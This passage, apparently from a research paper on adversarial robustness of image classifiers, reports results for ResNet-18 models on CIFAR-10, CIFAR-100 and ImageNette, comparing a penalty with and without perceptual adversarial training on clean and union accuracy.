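| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, L2 | 88.5 → 85.2 | 66.7 → 67.4 | 6.4 → 13.4 | 0.8 → 34.4 | 0.3 → 11.8 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNette, L-infinity | 80.6 → 78.0 | 49.6 → 50.8 | 32.4 → 35.6 | 34.3 → 42.4 | 25.7 → 31.8 |
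| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 54.9 → 49.0 | 22.7 → 25.0 | 12.6 → 16.5 | 4.0 → 5.0 | 2.4 → 3.5 |

The penalty leaves robustness to the training attack unchanged or slightly better, and it mostly helps against warping and larger noise. The loss in clean accuracy varies widely. The L2-trained ResNet-18 gains 11 points of union accuracy and loses 3 points of clean accuracy, while the L-infinity-trained wide ResNet gains 14 and loses 13. The penalty helps little on CIFAR-100.

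The penalty works best together with perceptual adversarial training. At the LPIPS limit of 0.5, it raises union accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 2.1% with perceptual adversarial training alone to 24.9%, and lowers clean accuracy only from 86.6% to 85.1%. Accuracy under L-infinity noise falls from 38.8% to 31.4%. At the limit of 1, union accuracy rises by just one percentage point, but accuracy under the strong perceptual attack rises from 9.8% to 30.8%.

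Kaufmann and colleagues tested the same combination on 100-class ImageNet-UA, whose attacks neither method had used. The combination reached a UA2 of 29.5%, 3.3 points higher than PAT alone and 12 higher than L-infinity training. Its clean accuracy was 69.4%, about 10 points below that of the L-infinity-trained network.
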